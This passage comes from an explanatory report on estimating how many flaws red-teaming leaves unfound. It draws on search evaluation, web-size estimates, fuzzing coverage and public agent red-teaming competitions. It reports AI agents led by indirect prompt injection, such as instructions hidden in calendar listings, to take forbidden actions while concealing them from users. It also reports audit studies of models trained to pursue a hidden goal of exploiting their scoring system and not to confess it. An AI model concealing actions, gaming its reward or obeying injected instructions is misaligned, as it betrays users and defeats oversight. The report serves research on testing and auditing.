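In 2016 participants also had to "call their shot" by declaring when they would stop because further effort would be disproportionate to the benefit. They could continue afterwards, but the organisers recorded their recall at that point. The organisers' own baseline system was set to call its shot once the number of irrelevant documents it had submitted exceeded 1,000 plus half the number of relevant ones. If it had found 400 relevant documents, for example, it would do so after submitting more than 1,200 irrelevant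 ones.

The main test used 34 topics and about 290,000 emails from Jeb Bush's time as governor of Florida. Systems derived from the baseline had reached about 95 per cent recall when they signalled that the search was complete. The two teams that relied partly on human searchers reached about 75 per cent. Both results are far better than the 20 per cent in the STAIRS study, although the STAIRS searchers had much older technology and no server to judge each document for them.

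The 95 per cent figure depends on the organisers' own list of relevant documents. They judged only the documents they had selected through repeated searches and machine learning. Any relevant emails that both this process and the systems missed would not lower the measured recall.

As a check, three other assessors judged a weighted sample of 50 documents for each topic. Even the best systems had a recall of only about 70 per cent by any one of these assessors' standards. Part of the drop is probably due to assessors disagreeing about relevance rather than systems missing documents, and 50 documents per topic is a small sample. The declared stopping points could be scored only because there was an independent estimate of the total number of relevant documents. A red team can also declare that it has finished, but nobody can score that declaration in the same way without a count of the flaws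 it has missed.

### A sampling frame for prompts

To apply these methods to an AI model, the organisers would need either a list of prompts or a distribution from which they can draw prompts with known probabilities. A distribution is easy to specify. For instance, a program could choose twenty tokens at random, but nearly all of the prompts would be gibberish, and the failure rate on gibberish is of little interest. A program that fills in templates would produce more sensible prompts, but the estimate would hold only for those templates.

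Logged user traffic is a more useful frame. Suppose a developer has a log of ten million conversations, and an automatic filter has flagged 10,000 of them as possibly harmful. Reviewers read 1,000 of the flagged conversations and find 300 harmful responses. They also read 10,000 of the remaining 9,990,000 and find two. Weighting the two samples by 10 and 999 gives estimates of 3,000 harmful conversations among those flagged and about 2,000 among the rest. The failure rate is about five in 10,000, and the filter's recall is about 60 per cent. This does measure recall, though the estimate is as fragile as the earlier one because it depends on only two unflagged cases.

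The reviewers could also record whether each harmful response involved a flaw that was already in the red-teaming pool. This would show what share of the log's harmful conversations came from flaws in the pool. But a flaw that affected 1,000 conversations counts 1,000 times as much toward this share as one that affected a single conversation. A flaw that no user has triggered doesn't count at all, even if the reviewers read the whole log.

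Attackers don't choose prompts the way ordinary users do. If a kind of request appears once in a million conversations and always produces a harmful response, a sample of 100,000 conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of including it. An attacker who has worked out the request can send it every time. Sampling from the log therefore estimates the model's failure rate in ordinary use, not the share of its flaws that an attacker could find. The missing mass has the same limitation, because it also depends on who is searching.

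Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, states formally that a clean result on prompts from one distribution sets no upper limit on the failure rate under another unless some assumption links the two. All the harmful responses could come from a kind of prompt that is almost absent from the test but makes up nearly all of what the model later receives.

Kaur also compared two standard sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user queries. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries, by two measures of textual similarity. This comparison covers only ordinary use, so the test prompts might still resemble real attacks. Checking that would require a large collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none that is public.

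### What a clean result can prove

Even when the test prompts come from the right distribution, a clean result may prove little. Kaur asks how far it should change someone's mind about two hypotheses: that a model produces harmful output at a rate p<sub>u</sub>, or at a lower rate p<sub>s</sub>. If a test of n prompts produces no harmful output, the likelihood ratio is

Λ = [(1 − p<sub>u</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>s</sub>)]<sup>n</sup>.

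Λ is the probability of a clean result from the riskier model divided by the probability of a clean result from the safer one. Multiplying the odds that the model is the riskier one by Λ gives the new odds, so a ratio of 1 means the test provided no evidence. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. The table shows what a clean result on 520 prompts would mean for someone who initially thought the two hypotheses equally likely.

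| Riskier rate | Safer rate | Chance that the riskier model passes | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the riskier rate after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.5% | 0.07 | 7% |
| 0.001 | 0.0005 | 59% | 0.77 | 44% |
| 0.0001 | 0.00005 | 95% | 0.97 | 49% |

A clean result is strong evidence against a harm rate of one in a hundred. A model with a rate of one in a thousand would usually pass the test, so the likelihood ratio of 0.77 barely changes the odds for that rate. Kaur therefore rejects the view that such tests are worthless, and recommends that developers report which harm rates their test was large enough to rule out.

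A larger test can detect rarer harms, but only up to a point. Suppose nobody can afford more than N trials, the safer rate is r times the riskier one, and a clean result must reduce the odds to at most τ times what they were. The riskier rate then has to be above approximately

p<sub>min</sub> = −ln τ / (N(1 − r)).

With 100,000 trials and both r and τ at one half, the boundary is about 1.4 in 100,000. For any harm rarer than that, even a perfect result on all 100,000 prompts can't halve the odds. If the result has to reduce the odds a hundredfold, the boundary rises to about 9 in 100,000. Kaur does not claim that any particular catastrophic harm is below the boundary, because nobody has measured the rates well enough to know.

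These calculations assume that the trials are approximately independent. Test prompts often come in families of paraphrases, and a model that refuses one paraphrase will probably refuse the others. Kaur applies a standard correction, which divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of a family and ρ is the correlation within it. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the 520 prompts count as only about 153 independent ones, and the likelihood ratio rises from 0.77 to about 0.93. The correction is approximate, but correlation always makes a clean result weaker evidence.

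Red-teamers can do better than a fixed list of prompts because they adapt to what the model does. Kaur extends the formula to them by replacing the two harm rates with a whole campaign's probabilities of success against an unsafe model and a safe one. If these are 90 and 10 per cent, one failed campaign gives a likelihood ratio of 0.11. With harm rates of 0.001 and 0.0005, a fixed test would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence. A procedure that discriminates well between safe and unsafe models is therefore more efficient than a larger test. But a campaign of a hundred prompts counts as only one trial, because each prompt depends on the last reply.

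A campaign can have a high success rate and still be uninformative, which is one of several reasons to distrust the attack success rate as a measure of a test's worth. If a campaign succeeds against 90 per cent of unsafe models and 85 per cent of safe ones, five such campaigns that fail provide slightly less evidence of safety than a single failure of the more discriminating campaign. If it succeeds equally often against both, its failure provides no evidence.

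Kaur's percentages are illustrative and do not come from real campaigns. To measure the first probability, testers need a model known to be unsafe. Kaur notes that developers often build such models but hardly ever report how often their tests succeed against them. The second is harder to measure because it requires a model known to be acceptably safe. Testers who use a model with a known flaw also learn only how well a campaign finds that flaw. The likelihood ratio stays at 1 for any kind of flaw the campaign cannot reach, no matter how many campaigns they run.

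## Tests of overlap estimates against known totals

Researchers can check an overlap estimate if they already know the total or later measure it another way. Such cases are rare, because people seldom estimate a total that they could count. In the most famous example, the size of the web in the 1990s, nobody made a definite count, but several groups estimated it at about the same time by different methods. Software testing provides stricter tests, because testers can explore a small enough program completely.

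### Counting the early web

A search engine can return only the pages in its index, which lists the pages that its crawler (a program that follows links) has visited. Each index is like one contributor's list. In February 1995 the search engine Lycos had recorded 1,647,617 web addresses. A week of new crawling produced 182,672 addresses, of which 101,260 were already recorded. *Measuring the Web with Lycos* treats that week's addresses as an independent random sample and puts the web at 2.825 million addresses, although its figures give about 2.97 million. The same crawler produced both lists, so both were likely to include pages with many links pointing to them and to miss pages with none.

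Later studies compared competing engines. In *A technique for measuring the relative size and overlap of public Web search engines*, Bharat and Broder sent thousands of random queries to AltaVista, HotBot, Excite and Infoseek. They picked a random page from the first 100 results of each query. To check whether the other engines had that page, they searched them for about eight of its rarest words.

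In November 1997 AltaVista had about half of the pages from each of the other three engines. Bharat and Broder took this consistency as a sign that the engines had built their indexes independently, and inferred that AltaVista had half of the web. Its index held about 100 million pages, so the web had at least 200 million.

But a constant overlap is weak evidence of independence. In the earlier example of a thousand flaws, 200 of them easy, each team finds 65 per cent of any other team's flaws. This overlap stays the same however many equally able teams take part, yet each team finds only 20 per cent of all the flaws. If all the engines tend to index the same popular pages, AltaVista could likewise have half of each rival's index but much less than half of the web.

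Bharat and Broder recognised this problem. They noted that all the engines favoured well-connected pages with a lot of content, so AltaVista probably had less than half of the web and the true total was probably above 200 million pages. Their random queries also tended to select long pages, which several engines were likely to have. When they drew pages directly from AltaVista's index instead, preliminary results showed less overlap.

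Bharat and Broder's estimate also depended on which engine's reported size they used to convert percentages into pages. Their overlaps implied about 32 million pages for Excite and 17 million for Infoseek, but the website Search Engine Watch reported 55 million and 30 million. Scaling from Excite's reported size instead of AltaVista's would have raised their estimate of the web's size from 200 million pages to about 340 million. Reported sizes may have included duplicates and dead pages, so it is hard to say which estimate was better.

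### Growth or dependence

Steve Lawrence and C. Lee Giles made a higher estimate from data collected a month later. They ran queries from employees of their own research institute on six engines, measured the overlap and used published index sizes to reach a total, according to *Estimating search engine index size variability* (van den Bosch, Bogers and de Kunder, 2016). Lawrence and Giles's 1998 article in *Science*, "Searching the World Wide Web", gave a lower bound of 320 million pages.

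Their next estimate, published in 1999, was 800 million pages and did not use overlap. They tested random internet addresses to estimate the number of web servers, then multiplied that number by the average number of pages on a sample of servers. Chalmers, reporting on the study that year, put the number of servers at nearly three million.

Growth of the web could account for most of the increase from 320 million pages in December 1997 to 800 million in February 1999, when Lawrence and Giles sampled the servers. Bharat and Broder cite a forecast that the web would double every year. At that rate, 320 million pages would have become about 720 million by February 1999. The difference between the two figures therefore does not show that the overlap method missed 60 per cent of the web.

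A re-analysis of the 1997 data avoids this difficulty. Fienberg, Johnson and Junker (1999), in *Classical multilevel and Bayesian approaches to population size estimation using multiple lists*, had used the web as an example of how differences between items create dependence between lists. They adapted the Rasch model, which educational researchers use to separate students' abilities from the difficulty of test questions. For search engines, it can be written as

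log[p<sub>ij</sub> / (1 − p<sub>ij</sub>)] = θ<sub>i</sub> + β<sub>j</sub>,

where p<sub>ij</sub> is the probability that engine j has page i, θ<sub>i</sub> describes how easy the page is to find, and β<sub>j</sub> describes how much the engine covers. The model treats the engines as independent for any one page, so all the dependence between their indexes comes from differences in θ.

Dobra and Fienberg (2004), in *How Large Is the World Wide Web?*, applied a version of this model to search-engine query data. According to van den Bosch and colleagues, Dobra and Fienberg's estimate for 1998 was about 788 million pages, more than twice Lawrence and Giles's figure. The web's growth cannot explain that gap, which comes from a different analysis of the original study.

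| Estimate | When the data were collected | Method | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bharat and Broder | November 1997 | Overlap of four engines, assumed independent | At least 200 million |
| Lawrence and Giles | December 1997 | Overlap of six engines | At least 320 million |
| Dobra and Fienberg | Re-analysis of the data above | Overlap, allowing for heterogeneity | 788 million |
| Lawrence and Giles | February 1999 | Random sample of servers | 800 million |

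The last two figures are suspiciously close. If the web already had 788 million pages at the end of 1997 and doubled every year, it should have had nearly 1.8 billion by February 1999. Either growth was much slower, the re-analysis was too high, or the server sample was too low. The server sample could plausibly have been too low, because Stanford NLP's *Index size and estimation* notes that many websites can share one internet address and that some servers refuse the sampling requests. The re-analysis is also uncertain, because its estimate of the number of pages that no engine had depends on how the model extends the range of θ beyond the pages that the engines had.

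The web studies therefore show that allowing for heterogeneity can more than double an overlap estimate, but they do not show which estimate was closest to the truth. Bharat and Broder put the four engines' combined coverage at about 160 million pages. Their combined recall would be 80 per cent if the web had 200 million pages, 50 per cent if it had 320 million, and 20 per cent if it had 788 million.

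Even the size of the web was poorly defined. A server can generate a new page for any address someone types, so the number of possible pages has no limit. Researchers had to count only pages that the major search engines would consider indexing.

### Literature searches

Medical researchers have used overlap for a smaller search problem, estimating how many studies a systematic review has missed when it tries to find every study on a question. *Use of the capture-recapture technique to evaluate the completeness of systematic literature searches* (Spoor, Airey and colleagues, 1996) looked for probable randomised trials in the journal *Diabetic Medicine* from January 1984 to October 1994, using a Medline search and a separate hand search of the journal.

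Because the simple overlap formula is biased in small samples, they also used a version by the statistician Douglas Chapman:

N̂ = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1.

This version also gives an estimate when two lists have nothing in common, because it avoids dividing by zero. If the two teams in the earlier example each found 40 hard flaws and shared none, Chapman's formula would estimate a total of 1,680, though that estimate would still be very uncertain.

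Both formulas gave an estimate of 160 trials (95 per cent confidence interval 158 to 164). The two searches had therefore missed an estimated two trials (interval zero to six), which implies a combined recall of about 99 per cent.

There is some reason to believe this estimate, because the two searches missed articles for fairly different reasons. The hand search missed some through human error, while the Medline search missed some because of poor indexing or because an abstract did not describe the study's design. Independence is therefore more plausible here than it was for web crawlers. But both searches could have missed an article that described its methods badly throughout, and Spoor and colleagues warn that positive dependence would make their estimate too low. The interval covers only chance variation. Nobody made a third, more thorough search to check whether two trials really were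 missing.

The hand search also limits how far dependence can lower the estimate. The overlap cannot exceed the shorter list, so the estimate, n₁n₂/m, cannot be smaller than the longer list. If the better search finds 95 per cent of the articles, the estimate must be at least 95 per cent of the true total, but if the better of two red teams has found only 20 per cent of a model's flaws, the estimate could be as low as 20 per cent of the total.

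Overlap estimates are thus safest when at least one contributor has found nearly everything. In the journal study, a person had gone through a finite set of issues, which was an independent reason to expect that they had missed little. Red-teamers have no such set to go through.

### Software testing as species discovery

Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, treats fuzzing, the testing of software with machine-generated inputs, as a problem in ecology. Each input is like an animal caught in a survey, and its species is the part of the program it exercises or the bug it triggers. Testers want to know how many more parts of the program they could reach, much as an ecologist who has trapped some of a forest's insects wants to know how many species live there.

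Böhme's central hypothesis is that the rare species already found carry information about those still unseen, which is also the idea behind the Chao bound and the missing mass. Böhme tested an estimator of each kind on six open-source programs, with a combined 8.2 months of fuzzing. Their bias was reasonably low and decreased as testing continued.

Fuzzing suits such estimates better than red-teaming does. A fuzzer can try thousands of inputs a second, researchers can repeat the whole search many times, and every part of the code has its own identifier, so duplicates are unambiguous. If the estimates are inaccurate for fuzzing, they are unlikely to be more accurate for a pool of attacks.

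Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023), in *Reachable Coverage*, ran the most informative test. They counted basic blocks, which are stretches of code without branches, and tried seven estimators. These included three versions of the Chao bound and two "jackknife" estimators. The simpler jackknife is

N̂ = D + ((T − 1)/T) × Q₁,

where D is the number of items found, T the number of samples and Q₁ the number of items that appeared in exactly one sample. With many samples, it simply adds the items seen once to the total. For the two teams and a thousand flaws, it gives 340, slightly above the Chao bound of 308 and still far too low.

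Five of the test programs had fewer than 600 lines of code each, and the fuzzer reached everything it could in them within a million inputs, so the researchers knew the totals. In each run, all seven estimators were too low early on, later overshot, and then settled near the true totals. After this initial period, all but one were within 15 per cent on average, and the jackknife estimators did best.

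The results were worse for six real programs whose totals nobody knew. Liyanage and colleagues fuzzed each program 30 times, for a week each time, and compared the estimates made during the runs with the coverage the fuzzer had reached by the end. Any estimate below that final coverage was certainly too low, although an estimate above it might also have been too low.

| Program | Blocks reached in one day | Lowest and highest of seven estimates | Blocks reached in one week |
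|---|---|---|---|
| ffmpeg | 15,296 | 15,362 to 17,237 | 22,555 |
| freetype2 | 6,294 | 6,439 to 7,068 | 7,204 |
| gif2png | 486 | 486 (all seven) | 506 |
| jasper | 3,959 | 4,004 to 4,517 | 4,584 |
| jsoncpp | 1,113 | 1,113 (all seven) | 1,124 |
| readelf | 2,716 | 2,782 to 3,105 | 3,056 |

For five of the six programs, the fuzzer had passed all of the first day's estimates by the end of the week. On ffmpeg, which processes video, the estimates left between 66 and 1,941 blocks to find, but the fuzzer found another 7,259. Even the highest estimate was 24 per cent below the number of blocks reached by the end of the week. Liyanage and colleagues call these estimates "false peaks", after points on a mountain that climbers mistake for the summit.

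Estimators can agree and still be wrong. After a day of fuzzing gif2png, one of the two smallest programs, all seven estimates were that nothing was left to discover, but the fuzzer then reached another 20 blocks. On ffmpeg, the estimates still disagreed after a week, ranging from 22,685 to 75,424, a more than threefold difference due to the choice of formula.

The jackknife estimators had done best on the small programs but gave the two lowest estimates for ffmpeg after one day. An estimator's success on a problem small enough to solve completely was therefore a poor guide to its performance on a large one.

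A flattening curve of new finds can be equally misleading. Liyanage and colleagues examined week-long runs of 11 fuzzers on 32 programs. Coverage seemed to level off on an ordinary chart, but when they plotted it against the logarithm of time, only one program showed signs of reaching a limit. For most of the others, each tenfold increase in time added roughly the same number of new branches, so coverage kept growing but slowly enough that the curve looked flat.

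Liyanage and colleagues tested the estimators on large programs by treating the blocks reached in a week as the complete set, so that the total was known. They calculated how often inputs had hit each block and drew simulated inputs from those frequencies. The estimators were eventually accurate to within 3 per cent, but they gave almost no information about the total until the simulated fuzzer had run about a tenth of the inputs needed to find every block. Because the hit frequencies never changed in this simulation, the early errors came only from the large number of rare blocks.

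### Checking the estimators themselves

Small programs may be too easy a test, and the true total is seldom known for large ones. In *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025) propose to generate large programs whose structure is known in advance. The paper is a registered report, which sets out the methods before the experiments, so it contains no error rates. They plan to build 100 programs of about 100,000 lines each, fuzz each one 100 times for at least a day, and compare 12 estimators with the true totals. An estimator passes if its 90 per cent confidence interval consistently contains the true total.

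Another planned check does not need a known total. To use these estimators, researchers usually group a fuzzer's inputs into fixed periods and record what the inputs in each period reached. The length of the period, such as 5, 15 or 60 minutes, is arbitrary, so changing it should not change the estimated total much. If it does, the estimator is unreliable. A stable estimate could still be wrong, because every grouping leaves out the same undiscovered parts.

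Organisers of a red-teaming pool could try this on their own data by grouping attacks by hour, day or contributor. If one grouping produced an estimate of 300 flaws and another produced 900, they would have good reason not to publish either estimate.

In *Better Distributional Fit Does Not Improve Reachable Coverage Estimation in Fuzzing*, Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) used six mathematical distributions to model the pattern of discovery on seven programs. One fitted much better than the others by standard statistical criteria, but its estimates of the total were no more accurate than those from the existing methods. The fit can be judged only on parts of the program that the fuzzer has reached, but the estimate depends on the parts it hasn't reached. They also report that existing estimators often overestimate the total, whereas the 2023 study mostly found underestimates, so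 an evaluator can't correct the estimates by always adjusting in one direction.

### Searches that learn from their finds

Most of these methods assume that the chance of finding each item stays the same throughout the search. Modern fuzzers violate this assumption by design. When an input reaches new code, the fuzzer keeps it and tries variations on it, which makes nearby code easier to reach. Adaptive red-teaming systems do much the same when they build new attacks from earlier ones that worked or nearly worked.

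Suppose a tester has a one-in-a-million chance of finding a flaw on each try, and that finding a related weakness raises the chance to one in a hundred. In the first 10,000 tries, before finding the weakness, the tester has about a 1 per cent chance of finding the flaw. After finding the weakness, the tester has a 63 per cent chance of finding the flaw in another 100 tries. An estimate based on the first 10,000 tries would no longer apply, because the tester is now searching differently.

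Böhme and Liyanage (2021) studied this effect, which they call adaptive bias, in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*. They found that estimators designed for searches that do not learn substantially understate the chance of finding something new. A tester who stops when the estimated risk falls below a chosen limit might need a search orders of magnitude longer to bring the true risk that low.

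This seems to contradict Böhme's earlier finding that estimates worked reasonably well with an adaptive fuzzer. However, the errors in that study shrank as the search went on, so they could still be large when a tester decides to stop.

One proposed remedy is to wait until learning no longer helps much. The suggested signal is that the number of items seen once has fallen to the number seen twice. If all items are equally easy to find, the number still undiscovered is then at most the number seen once. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, have registered a plan to test this rule by comparing fuzzers with and without feedback and by using generated programs with known totals.

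The rule could fail badly on a pool of attacks. Of the thousand flaws in the earlier example, exactly one team finds 140 and both teams find 130. Because the two counts are almost equal, the rule would give an estimate of no more than about 140 undiscovered flaws, when the true number is 730. The teams in the example do not learn, so the error comes only from the mixture of easy and hard flaws.

A different kind of dependence can make the estimated risk too high. One input to a program often reaches many new blocks at once, because some code runs only after other code has run. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an example in which four blocks have been seen exactly once after 99 inputs. The usual Good–Turing estimate is 4/99, or about 4 per cent. The hundredth input enters a new part of the program and raises the number of blocks seen once to 1,021. The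 estimate becomes 1,021/100, or 10.21, although a probability cannot exceed 1.

The remedy is to count inputs instead of blocks. Three of the 100 inputs reached a block that no other input reached, so the estimated chance that the next input will reach something new is 3 per cent. In tests on eight real programs, this method's median error was one-fifth that of the usual estimate. A red-teaming pool could easily adopt the method by counting a long conversation that exposes ten otherwise unreported flaws as one conversation with something new, not as ten independent finds.

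Adaptive bias makes the estimated risk too low and this clustering makes it too high, so the two errors may partly cancel. Only measuring them on the system in question would show whether they do.

### Planting flaws on purpose

Red-teamers can create a known total by planting flaws in a model before others test it. If the organisers plant S flaws and the testers find s of them, recall on the planted flaws is exactly s/S. Software engineers have long used the same idea, called error seeding, to estimate the number of natural faults. If the testers also find n natural flaws, the estimate is

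N̂ = n × S / s.

If the organisers plant flaws, they can use the overlap formula with their list of planted flaws in place of one team's list of findings. This works only if the testers are as likely to find a planted flaw as a natural one.

Suppose the organisers plant 50 flaws in a model that has 1,000 natural ones, and all 50 happen to be easy to find. A team finds 40 of the planted flaws and 200 of the natural ones. Its recall on the planted flaws is 80 per cent, so dividing 200 by 0.8 gives an estimate of 250 natural flaws. If the organisers had planted 10 easy flaws and 40 hard ones, matching the proportions among the natural flaws, the team would have found about 10 of the 50, and the estimate would have been correct at 1,000. But the organisers could match those proportions only if they already knew what share of the natural flaws was hard.

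The Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023 tested recall on planted flaws in language models. Its organisers trained models to produce particular harmful outputs in response to secret phrases, called triggers. They gave participants the outputs and asked them to find the triggers. One score measured how closely submissions matched the planted triggers, and another measured how often submissions produced the intended output.

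Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024) report in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* that the best entries scored only about 0.16 on recall. Sentences drawn at random from text similar to the training examples did about as well. Participants could score high on producing the target output much more easily, because they found other phrases that had the same effect. Someone looking only at the attack success rate would have thought the search had gone well. This is also a problem for planted totals, because a planted trigger may not be the only one that produces the output.

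In more recent exercises, auditors must discover what is wrong without being told the harmful output. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal of exploiting errors in the system that scored its answers. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the goal, and three found it. The fourth could only converse with the model, as in ordinary red-teaming from outside a company, while the successful teams also had access to its internal workings and training data. With only one planted goal and four teams, the exercise provides little evidence about recall over a varied set of flaws.

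Automated auditors have had more trouble with the same model. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, report that their investigating agent identified the hidden goal in 13 per cent of attempts. Combining the findings of many parallel investigations raised the success rate to 42 per cent, so even the combined search usually missed a goal that was certainly there.

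*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is broader, with 56 models that each have one of 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. Auditors' success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Models that had learned it from specially written documents were easier to audit than models that had learned it from examples of the behaviour, and training a model not to confess made auditing harder still. If recall can change this much with the method of planting the same kinds of flaw, there is little reason to expect recall on natural flaws to match either figure.

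Planted flaws are more useful for revealing blind spots. If a team finds none of 20 flaws planted in long conversations, it would probably miss many natural flaws of that kind too. Finding all 20 would show that its methods can find flaws in long conversations, but the team could still miss natural flaws that are harder to trigger or involve harms nobody thought to plant.

Organisers could also test the overlap estimate on planted flaws. Suppose they plant 100 flaws, and two teams find 50 each, with 40 in common. The overlap gives an estimate of 62.5 planted flaws, which is 37.5 per cent too low because the teams' finds are not independent. Correcting the estimate for natural flaws by the same factor would assume that the teams' finds are equally dependent there, but the organisers would know that the independence assumption had failed for the planted flaws.

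## Public red-teaming competitions read as pools

Public red-teaming competitions are the closest existing counterpart to a TREC pool. Many people attack the same models, with the same list of forbidden behaviours and the same judges, and the organisers log both failed and successful attempts. But nobody has planted flaws in the models, so the organisers have no known total to check their results against. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran the two largest documented competitions. Both tested AI agents, language models that can use tools such as email or a database to carry out tasks.

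### The 2025 agent competition

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition, held from 8 March to 6 April 2025, in which almost 2,000 people tried to make 22 models break their rules in 44 scenarios. Each scenario had an agent with simulated tools, a forbidden outcome and written criteria for success. In one, a medical clerk's assistant had to keep other patients' records private. Participants talked to the agent directly in some scenarios and used indirect prompt injection in others, hiding instructions in material the agent would read, such as a calendar listing. The organisers hid the models' names and added scenarios in four waves.

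Each scenario used a program to check for the forbidden result, a vote by three language models, or both. Participants could appeal against a rejection, first to a stronger model and then to a person at the UK AI Security Institute. Prizes totalling $171,800 rewarded the number of successes, speed, and being first to break a particular model.

Gray Swan's (2025) per-model figures add up to about 1.8 million chats and 62,137 successes, a rate of 3.5 per cent. Participants broke every model on every behaviour, with success rates ranging from 1.5 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its reasoning mode to 6.5 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B.

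The top five entrants tied, with 924 "unique breaks" each. Since 924 is 21 times 44, a unique break was apparently one of 44 scenarios broken on one of 21 models, with one model left out. If so, all five entrants broke every combination of model and scenario. Their recall over these combinations was 100 per cent, a valid figure because the combinations form a finite list. But it shows only that each combination can be broken in at least one way. The pool averages more than 60 successes per combination, and these could be 60 rewordings of one attack or attacks on 60 different flaws.

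### The 2026 competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) describes a second competition, with 464 participants and $40,000 in prizes. It covered 13 models and 41 scenarios. The agent used tools such as email in 18 scenarios, wrote code in 15, and operated a computer through the screen in 8. Every attack was indirect, and in most scenarios an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final reply to the user.

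A program checked the action, and a language model scored the reply from 0 to 10, with a threshold of 7 on each criterion. The organisers carried that threshold over from earlier competitions without tuning it. They used both judges in 32 scenarios, only the program in 7 and only the language model in 2.

Participants could try an attack in unjudged chats and submit it for judging when they were satisfied. After removing duplicates, the organisers had 271,588 chats, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes, so 3.2 per cent of chats and 12.8 per cent of submissions succeeded. Dziemian and colleagues report the rate per chat, which counts an attack that worked but was never submitted as a failure.

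The results cover 37 scenarios and exclude four from a pilot round. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants broke Gemini in all 37 scenarios but Opus in only 13. Opus may still be breakable in the other 24, because it received about 12,000 attempts, or 320 per scenario. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds on a scenario, there is a 73 per cent chance that 320 attempts will all fail.

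### Successes that rise in line with attempts

When Dziemian and colleagues plotted successes against attempts for each model, the lines were roughly straight. In the company blog post *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, Dziemian (2026) writes that there was "no sign of a plateau". But the lines can't show that the models have many more flaws than anyone found.

The organisers removed a success as a duplicate only if its text was identical to another aimed at the same model and scenario. An attack with one altered comma counted as new, and so did the same text used on a second model. The curve therefore counts attack texts rather than the flaws they exploit. If someone has a template that works 3% of the time and rewords it slightly for every attempt, they will have about 300 successes after 10,000 attempts and 600 after 20,000, all through one flaw. The line would look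 the same if every success had exploited a different flaw. A straight line means that the success rate stayed constant, and there are unlimited ways to reword an attack.

Some of the curves became steeper between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts. For two models, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1, sharp rises coincided with the discovery of templates that worked in many scenarios. Successes came faster because participants were reusing these templates.

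The finding still matters in practice, because it means a developer can't expect attackers to run out of working texts. To learn whether attackers were running out of flaws to exploit, the organisers would have to plot when each distinct flaw first appeared, as fuzzing researchers plot when each part of a program is first reached. They would need a rule for deciding when two attacks exploit the same flaw.

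### What counts as one flaw

Suppose team A has 40 successful attacks and team B has 30. The organisers merge the two lists in three ways: by exact text, by similarity of wording, and by the underlying cause of the failure. They then apply Chapman's version of the overlap formula, which works even when the lists have no attacks in common.

| Merging rule | Team A | Team B | Shared | Distinct | Estimated total | Apparent recall |
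|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact text | 40 | 30 | 0 | 70 | 1,270 | 6% |
| Similar wording | 16 | 12 | 4 | 24 | 43 | 56% |
| Same cause | 6 | 5 | 4 | 7 | 7.4 | 95% |

Every row has the same attacks, but the organisers could report that the teams have found almost nothing or almost everything, depending on the merging rule.

Real pools shrink just as much. *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyses Tensor Trust, an online game in which players guard an account with instructions to a language model and attack one another's accounts. Its log holds 563,349 attack records, but only 271,378 distinct texts once differences in capital letters and spacing are ignored. Grouping texts with similar strings of characters reduces these to 121,226 families, which is probably still more than the number of distinct techniques. A research assistant who didn't know the study's questions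 compared 30 pairs of texts that a slightly looser threshold would have grouped together, and judged that 73 per cent used the same technique. These were borderline pairs, so the share would be lower among pairs drawn from all families.

Dziemian and colleagues reduced their own data much further. They had a language model label the strategies in each submission, grouped the labels into nearly a thousand clusters, and condensed these to 27 strategies. The competition's results can thus be counted as 8,648 successes or as the 27 strategies used in them. The strategies are too broad to be flaws, since an average attempt used four of them and one is simply claiming a valid justification for the harmful action.

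In both competitions, researchers turned each attack into a list of numbers representing its meaning and linked attacks whose lists were close. The cut-off was 0.9 in 2025 and 0.8 in 2026, on a scale where 1 is identical. The researchers treated every chain of linked attacks as one cluster, so two quite different attacks can end up together if a series of intermediate ones connects them. Two attacks that exploit the same weakness in different words can also end up in separate clusters.

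Merging attacks by cause is closest to what a developer needs. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of published attacks on agents, counts two attacks separately only if they differ in mechanism, in the part of the system they target, or in conditions such as the access an attacker needs. Differences in wording, victim model or objective don't matter. The review lists 284 attacks. Under this rule, breaking 13 models the same way in 20 scenarios would be one entry, whereas the competitions would count at least 260 successes.

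Someone still has to judge what the mechanism is. One possible test is to repair the system and see which attacks the repair stops. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) did something close to this in *Adaptive Adversaries*, adding a paragraph that told models to distrust later additions that contradict the main text. In two scenarios that relied on forged authority, successes out of 45 fell from 13 to 0 in one and from 10 to 0 in the other. In a third, where the model leaked a password, successes stayed at 18. It would be reasonable to merge the first two and count the third separately. But if the repair were broad, such as refusing all outside documents, this test would also merge flaws that have little in common.

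Another option is to avoid strict merging. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) calculates an effective number of attacks,

N<sub>eff</sub> = (Σ w<sub>v</sub>)² / Σ w<sub>u</sub>w<sub>v</sub>ρ<sub>uv</sub>,

where w<sub>v</sub> is the weight of attack v, the lower sum runs over all pairs, including each attack with itself, and ρ<sub>uv</sub> is the share of building blocks that attacks u and v have in common, ignoring blocks that every attack contains. Ten equally weighted attacks with nothing in common count as 10. If every pair shares 80 per cent of its blocks, they count as 100/82, or about 1.2. This is a fairer measure of a pool's variety than the number of texts, though it says nothing about attacks outside the pool.

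### Pooling three automated attackers

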